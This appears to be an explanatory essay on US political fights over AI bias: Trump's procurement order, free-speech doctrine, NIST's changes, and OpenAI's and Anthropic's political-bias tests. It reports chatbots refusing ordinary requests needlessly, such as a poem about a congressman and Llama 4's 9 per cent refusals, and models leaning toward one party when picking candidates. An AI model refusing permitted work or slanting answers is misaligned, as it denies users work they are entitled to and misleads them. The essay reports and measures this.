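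Under Trump, Department of Energy contracts now require vendors to test for "demographic" bias as well as ideological bias. Testing for demographic bias is bias mitigation in the ordinary sense, which the committee's staff called censorship when the Biden administration encouraged it.

The clause applies only where AI is a predominant part of what the department is buying, and it does not cover the contracts under which outside organisations run most of the national laboratories. Systems used for national security are exempt, though the department encourages its staff to follow the rules for them where practicable. Vought's guidance expires in December 2027 unless the budget director extends it.

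### The government as a buyer

Under the four factors lower courts use, the order looks more coercive than the commitments. It comes from the president, it is mandatory for agencies, and it specifies what a vendor will lose. Its defenders make a good point that the government is acting as a buyer. The order says the federal government should be "hesitant to regulate" AI models in the private marketplace but has an obligation not to buy models that sacrifice accuracy to ideology.

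A buyer can normally specify what it wants. If an agency puts a chatbot on its website to explain disability benefits, the chatbot's answers are the agency's own speech, and the Supreme Court accepts that the government may choose the views it expresses. Other uses involve hardly any opinion. Lawfare mentioned that the Food and Drug Administration reportedly uses a language model to help review plans for clinical trials. Companies have no constitutional right to sell the agency a model that does this badly.

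The reply comes from the doctrine of unconstitutional conditions, under which the government may set terms for the work it pays for but may not use the payment to control what the recipient says elsewhere. In 2013 the Supreme Court struck down a rule that groups taking federal money for AIDS work abroad must adopt a policy opposing prostitution, because the rule made them profess a belief as their own. In 1996 the Court held that the First Amendment also protects contractors from losing government work for what they say, in a case about a Kansas rubbish haulier who had criticised his county's officials.

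Which side is right about AI depends a good deal on engineering. If a vendor can satisfy an agency by adding hidden instructions for federal users, the condition affects only the version the government buys, and the public chatbot can stay the same. But training is expensive, and companies often train one model to sell to everybody, so a condition that requires different training also changes what the public gets. The order's reference to models "developed in accordance with" its principles suggests that it covers training, while its disclosure option suggests that vendors may be able to comply without changing how they train.

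The government probably has the better argument when the order is applied to a tool that only federal employees use. Its argument would be much weaker if an agency dropped a vendor because of what the vendor's public chatbot said about systemic racism, or if officials indicated that it might. Trump's appeal to all American companies is permissible as persuasion, but a court would consider it when judging how companies understood the order.

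The order is also hard to reconcile with the December 2024 report, in which the committee's staff recommended that the government not "condition federal funding" on a company's policies for what goes into or comes out of its models. Seven months later, Trump made federal purchases depend on such policies. The worry behind the recommendation is that federal money gives officials influence over what models produce. That worry applies to purchases too, because a company with a billion-dollar contract has at least as much to lose as a university with a grant. A Republican could respond that the staff had grants in mind, and that buying software is different from paying for research. That distinction has some legal force, but it doesn't resolve the worry about influence.

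### The order against state laws

On the day Vought issued his guidance, Trump signed another order, against state regulation of AI. It told the Commerce Department to identify burdensome state laws, including any that require models to alter their "truthful outputs". It also created a Justice Department task force to challenge state laws in court and threatened to withhold some federal broadband money from states with burdensome laws. Its main example was a Colorado law against algorithmic discrimination, which the order said might force models to produce false results.

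This is the committee's argument applied to a state legislature instead of the White House. It holds for some outputs, such as a model's correct report that two groups repay loans at different rates, because a law requiring it to report equal rates would make its output false. It doesn't hold for the CV test, because giving the same CV a lower score under a different name isn't truthful. A state law also differs from jawboning because it is public, a legislature has voted for it, and a company that objects can sue.

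Three months earlier, in *Ranking Member Raskin's Opening Statement at Hearing on Federal Preemption*, Raskin (2025) had defended the states' right to regulate AI. He pointed out that 17 Republican governors had opposed an attempt in Congress to stop states from doing so. He talked about consumer safety and innovation, not censorship.

### Critics of one administration and critics of both

Raskin does not appear to have commented publicly on the March 2025 letters or the "Preventing Woke AI" order, so his view of them has to be inferred from his many statements on the wider dispute. In *Ranking Member Raskin Delivers Remarks Before European Parliament on Republicans' Overblown Claims* (2026), he accused Republicans of using hearings on European speech rules to "change the subject" from the Trump administration's treatment of universities, broadcasters, law firms and protesters.

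Raskin also disputed their evidence. The House Judiciary Committee's *New Report Exposes European Commission Decade-Long Campaign to Censor American Speech* (2026) said that subpoenaed company documents showed European officials successfully pressing platforms to change their worldwide rules. He said the documents showed companies working on geofencing, or applying German rules to users in Germany and American rules to users in the United States. Both could be right, since a company might have changed a worldwide rule a few years ago and now be separating its rules by country. It is difficult for outsiders to check because many of the documents are not public.

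Raskin himself makes the coercion argument against Trump officials. The House Judiciary Committee Democrats' *Ranking Member Raskin Expands Investigation into Apple and Google* (2026) describes how the companies removed or blocked apps that people used to report the locations of immigration agents. They acted within days of a public demand by then-Attorney General Pam Bondi, without a formal legal request. A federal judge has since granted a preliminary injunction, finding that officials had probably violated the First Amendment by coercing companies to remove speech about immigration enforcement, including an app.

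This is much stronger evidence than the committee has against the Biden White House over AI, because a named official with power to prosecute made a specific demand and the removal quickly followed. The administration says the apps endanger agents, which might justify a law or a court order but does not make the removal voluntary. By the same reasoning, Democrats ought to be uneasy about the official who was "considering our options" for dealing with Facebook.

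On the day Trump signed the order, Ed Markey, a Democratic senator from Massachusetts, wrote to the heads of companies including Alphabet, Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, urging them to fight it. Senator Markey's office (2025) called the order "patently unconstitutional", although the same letters said its details were still unclear. His better argument was that companies with large federal contracts would have a financial reason to avoid answers that upset the administration. He added that this would be wrong even if the claims of liberal bias were accurate, and he objected to Republicans' use of congressional investigations for the same purpose.

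Markey also complained of a double standard. Grok, xAI's chatbot, had posted that its maker "tried to train me to appeal to the right", and Republicans in Congress had not reacted. But a chatbot's account of its own training is poor evidence. In his letters, Markey did not discuss whether the Biden commitments had pressured the same companies.

The civil liberties groups are harder to place by party. FIRE, Lukianoff's group, filed briefs supporting the NRA and opposing the Biden administration in the two 2024 cases. In *FIRE statement on Murthy v. Missouri*, Corn-Revere complained that the justices had "sidestepped" the question despite "reams of evidence" of government pressure. FIRE has also criticised companies that yield to Trump. The resource list in its *Bantam Books, Inc., et al. v. Sullivan et al* includes its October 2025 Senate testimony on jawboning and an article from the same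 month that calls YouTube cowardly for "caving to Trump".

The American Civil Liberties Union represented the NRA against Vullo, an official in a Democratic state administration, as The Volokh Conspiracy's *Unanimous First Amendment Victory for the NRA (Represented by the ACLU)* records. That shows a willingness to defend an unpopular client on principle, but it does not show what the ACLU thinks of either administration's AI policy. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Knight Institute Welcomes Supreme Court Decision in NRA v. Vullo* praised the ruling in the NRA's favour. In the case about Biden and the platforms, both the Knight Institute and the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, filed briefs that supported neither side.

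## What the investigation has meant for bias and safety teams

The Judiciary Committee cannot order a company to retrain a model or close a team. If its letters changed anything, they probably made people more cautious. A manager might shelve a project, for example, because she fears that a congressman will read her emails aloud. In a chilling effect like this, people give up lawful speech or research for fear of official punishment. The effect is hard to document because a project that nobody proposed leaves no record.

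Most of the documented changes since early 2025 came from the White House and the agencies under it, or from work companies had already begun. Most of the harm to fairness research is feared rather than documented.

### Ellis Monk's skin-tone scale

About six weeks after Jordan's letters, the Associated Press article *Tech Industry Tried Reducing AI Bias* (2025) reported that researchers worried the new political mood was discouraging work to make technology serve everyone. (It called the letters subpoenas and counted fifteen companies instead of sixteen.) Its main example was Ellis Monk, a Harvard sociologist who studies discrimination based on skin tone. Google had asked him several years earlier for help with software that interprets images. The software had inherited a long-standing problem with cameras, which made people with dark skin look bad.

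Monk's scale has ten reference shades, from very light to very dark. A team testing a phone camera can sort several thousand photographs of faces by the nearest shade, run the camera's software on all of them, and compare how often it misses a face or gets the exposure wrong at each shade. If errors increase towards the dark end, engineers can add photographs of darker-skinned people to the training data or adjust the exposure, then test again. Google's previous standard was decades old and designed for doctors treating white patients. A scale with few dark shades groups together people with very different skin tones, so a fault that affects only the darkest skin may not show up in the average.

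None of this suppresses a view. Correcting how a camera exposes dark faces withholds nothing from anyone, and users with light skin get the same pictures as before. Making face recognition more accurate wouldn't censor anyone either. Government scientists found during Trump's first term that it worked unevenly by race, gender or age, and police in several American cities have wrongly arrested Black men after false matches.

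Image generators are a harder case because testers can use the scale to measure which skin tones appear when people ask for a surgeon, but not to decide which ones should appear. The Associated Press cited a study in which popular generators drew the surgeon as a white man about 98 per cent of the time, far above the real share. Lowering that figure to the real share makes the pictures more accurate, but lowering it further is a decision about what the world ought to look like. Google's decisions of that kind led to the trouble with Gemini.

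Monk does not think his scale is in danger, since dozens of products already use it and Google wants customers in India, China and Africa. But he fears for the funding of future projects like it, because of the political mood and the pressure to get products to market quickly. That pressure is separate from the politics; ChatGPT's arrival in 2022 had already pushed companies like Google to be less cautious.

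The Associated Press named no company that had cut or renamed a fairness team. It did report that technology companies had retreated from their workplace diversity programmes, but those concern staffing, not how well a camera works on dark skin. It also reported that the Trump administration had cut hundreds of science, technology and health grants that touched on diversity, and described the administration's influence on commercial AI as "more indirect". The grant cuts were a definite loss for the researchers affected, but the administration made them, not the committee.

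### The federal standards institute

The clearest changes were at the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a Commerce Department agency. Under Biden it housed the AI Safety Institute, which worked with outside researchers to test AI systems. In early 2025 NIST gave those researchers new terms. According to EMEA Tribune's *Under Trump, AI Scientists Are Told to Remove ‘Ideological Bias’*, the terms no longer listed "AI safety", "responsible AI" or "AI fairness" among the skills NIST expected, and they made "reducing ideological bias" a priority. References to authenticating content and labelling synthetic images also disappeared, although marking AI-generated material was one of the Biden commitments. The change is well reported because the Associated Press obtained a copy of the document.

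A partner laboratory could keep testing for errors that vary by skin tone after the phrase was deleted, but it would have good reason to think the agency was no longer interested.

The new wording sounds more like the White House's than Jordan's, which was "censorship". Vice President JD Vance had promised AI "free from ideological bias" at a summit in Paris in February 2025, a month before Jordan wrote to the companies. The committee may have helped to make the subject popular among Republicans, but NIST had a much more direct reason to change its terms, because it answers to the president through the commerce secretary.

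The AI Safety Institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation later in 2025, though preparations for the change apparently began before the letters. *Trump administration cuts 'Safety' from AI Safety Institute* said Reuters had reported that none of the institute's staff would accompany Vance to Paris. It also said the institute's first director, Elizabeth Kelly, announced her departure the same month.

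The AI Safety Consortium, a group of outside organisations that works with NIST, dropped "Safety" from its name around the end of May 2026 (FedScoop, *NIST AI consortium reemerges with new name, scope and call for members*). NIST said the new name reflected wider goals, including "AI innovation and adoption", and tied the change to Trump's AI action plan (The National, 2026). The consortium's six task groups still work on how to measure and evaluate AI, though a group that also exists to promote adoption may choose different things to test.

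That action plan, published in July 2025, also proposed revising NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary guide to finding and handling the risks of AI systems. The White House wanted to remove the framework's references to diversity, equity and inclusion, climate change and misinformation, Michigan Public (2025) reported. Neil Sahota, a technologist who advises the United Nations, said the administration's demands were "freaking tech companies out" because they were so nebulous. He was referring to the White House's demands, not to the committee's letters, which had been sent four months earlier.

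### How OpenAI and Anthropic test for political bias

In the autumn of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic both published tests of whether their chatbots treat opposing political sides alike, a change that outsiders can partly check.

For the test in OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025), researchers wrote about 500 questions on 100 topics. Each topic had five versions, running from an angry liberal question through a neutral one to an angry conservative one. On immigration, for example, one question called border enforcement racist and another called migration an invasion. A second model, GPT-5 thinking, then scored each answer from 0 to 1, with higher scores for more bias. It looked for five faults:

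- dismissing the user's view
- echoing and amplifying it
- stating political opinions as the model's own
- covering only one side
- refusing to answer without good reason

The older models scored no worse than 0.138, and OpenAI found about 30 per cent less bias in GPT-5. Angry liberal questions led to more biased answers than angry conservative ones did. This might reflect a political bias in the models, but the liberal and conservative questions were not exact counterparts, so some of the difference may come from the wording.

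OpenAI also estimated that fewer than 0.01 per cent of ChatGPT's real answers show signs of political bias. Most people ask a chatbot about things like recipes, code and homework, so the share would be tiny even if many of its political answers were slanted. An OpenAI model also did the grading, using OpenAI's own standard. *OpenAI wants to stop ChatGPT from validating users’ political views* objected that the company never defined bias. That is a little unfair, since the five faults amount to a working definition, but they mostly concern the manner of an answer, so a model could avoid all five and still get a fact wrong in one party's favour.

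Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) used paired prompts, the method that Vought's guidance later mentioned. A model might have to argue for the Democrats' health policy and then, separately, for the Republicans'. A grader compared the two answers for depth, engagement and strength of evidence across 1,350 pairs on 150 topics.

Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 97 per cent for even-handedness, Grok 4 scored 96, and Anthropic's own Claude Opus 4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 95 and 94. Anthropic treated these four scores as similar. GPT-5 scored 89. Meta's Llama 4 scored lowest, at 66, and refused most often, at 9 per cent.

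Some of those gaps depend on the setup. Anthropic ran Claude with its usual hidden instructions, including a request to be even-handed, but ran GPT-5 and Gemini with none. It acknowledged that such instructions can make an appreciable difference. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was the main grader, so Anthropic repeated part of the grading with GPT-5. The two agreed on even-handedness 92 per cent of the time, compared with 85 per cent for human graders in a similar exercise. They differed most over Llama 4, so its low score is the least reliable. According to Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude*, GPT-5 sometimes passed a pair in which one answer sounded helpful but didn't engage with the request.

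The test also rewards equal treatment, which is not always the same as accuracy. If the evidence strongly favours one side of a factual dispute, a model that argues both sides equally well may mislead people. More broadly, Anthropic said there is "no agreed-upon definition of political bias".

Anthropic and OpenAI had both started this work before Jordan wrote to them in March 2025. Anthropic has trained its models to avoid strong partisan stances since early 2024, and has reported on political bias with each new model since February 2025. That same month, OpenAI added a commitment to "intellectual freedom" to its Model Spec, the public description of how it wants its models to behave. The committee's first hearing on AI and its December report came before OpenAI's change and could have contributed to it, but the March letters came too late to do so.

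Political pressure in general is a more likely influence. *OpenAI is trying to clamp down on ‘bias’ in ChatGPT* described the October 2025 test as following a "yearslong effort" to quiet conservatives' complaints, and Fortune (2025) placed Anthropic's announcement in the context of the administration's campaign against "woke AI". By then Trump had signed the order on federal purchases. Alejandra Montoya-Boyer of The Leadership Conference, a civil rights coalition, expected that order to have "massive influence" on the industry, in a report that FIPA, a Canadian information-rights group, republished. Her prediction is a fear rather than a documented effect, but the companies' interest in proving their neutrality is consistent with it.

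OpenAI rewrote its Model Spec again in October 2026, organising it around five values, including honesty and minimising harm (OpenAI, in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*). The model may still take a political side when a user asks it to, but should otherwise approach questions objectively (Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values*). OpenAI admitted that its models "do not yet fully reflect" the document. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter on AI, compared the versions line by line and found the new one "philosophically and practically similar" to the old (Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*).

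### Whether the critics improved the models

A Republican could reasonably say that the pressure worked. The faults were real. Andrew Hall, a political economist at Stanford, and two co-authors found that users overwhelmingly saw some of the most popular models as left-leaning. A small change to the prompt made many of the models more neutral and more trusted, Stanford Graduate School of Business reported. If the fix was that simple, it is fair to ask why companies hadn't already made it.

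OpenAI has effectively conceded the complaint about needless refusals. Its 2025 Model Spec includes the line "refusing to discuss a topic is itself a form of agenda", which Maginative's *7 Key Takeaways from OpenAI’s New Model Spec Update* described as a major shift from avoiding controversy. Lukianoff might have made the same criticism of ChatGPT's refusal to write a poem praising Jordan.

The improvement is incomplete and depends on the test. In October 2026 the research studio Convovo asked two models whom to vote for in nearly 500 midterm races and told them to name one candidate without hedging. OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol chose the Democrat in 97 per cent of its answers, and Grok 4.7 chose the Republican in 92 per cent (Bot Mutiny, *Grok, GPT Midterm Picks Split by Party, Study Finds*, 2026). GPT chose the Democrat in 57 of 67 heavily Republican districts. OpenAI replied that the researchers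 had used its developer interface, and that this doesn't reflect what people see in ChatGPT.

The 97 per cent figure is too lopsided to blame on the forced-choice format alone, though forced choices do exaggerate a lean, as Narayanan and Kapoor argued about an earlier study. The models' sources may explain part of the lean. Grok's searches turned up the website of Turning Point Action, a conservative campaign group, in 23 per cent of its answers. OpenAI left web search out of its 2025 test, so a model could do well on that test and still pick up a slant from its sources.

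If Washington made chatbots more balanced, then federal pressure changed what private companies' models produce, which is what the committee accused the Biden White House of doing. The companies made the change through bias mitigation. Anthropic, for instance, rewards a model in training for answers closer to the traits the company wants. Alondra Nelson, who led the White House science office for part of Biden's term, told the Associated Press that people who call AI ideologically biased are recognising the same problem that she and others had worked on for years. She doubted that the two camps would cooperate, and expected them to keep treating it as two different problems.

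### AI safety work and the censorship charge

The committee mainly objects to work on bias and misinformation, not to work on keeping models from helping someone make a weapon. But "safety" has become suspect along with "fairness", and NIST removed both words from its terms in the same revision. Michigan Public reported that Trump's supporters increasingly said safety guardrails end up censoring conservative views. Like Jordan in his letters, they don't separate content rules from safety work.

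The best-documented objections from people concerned with AI safety came in February 2025, when NIST was expected to lose staff. Jason Green-Lowe, who ran the advocacy group Center for AI Policy, told Fortune (2025) that cuts would deprive the country of "the eyes and ears we need" to spot nuclear and biological risks from AI. Brad Carson, president of Americans for Responsible Innovation, said in Axios (2025) that losing so many technical employees would "gravely undermine" American leadership in AI. Jim Secreto, a former Commerce Department official, added that even an administration that wanted a different policy would need nonpartisan experts to carry it out.

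They all commented three weeks before Jordan sent his letters, so none of them was responding to him, and they are advocates and a former official, not laboratory researchers. Monk and Nelson spoke after the letters, but about the political climate and the Trump administration. This evidence therefore includes no direct response to the investigation from a named safety researcher.

Green-Lowe and Carson defended safety work on grounds of national security and competition with China, which any Republican could accept without taking a position on fairness. In practice, this defense separates safety work from bias work. It is a sensible way to protect tests for biological weapons, but it doesn't help people who test face recognition for bias.

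The separation is harder to make inside a model, because a developer can use the same kind of training to discourage partisan opinions, stereotypes and instructions for making nerve gas. Under OpenAI's 2025 Model Spec, the model should discuss any topic, however controversial, unless the discussion would facilitate harm. A student could then ask why governments stockpiled nerve gas, or ask for the best case for keeping it, but the model would not explain how to make it.
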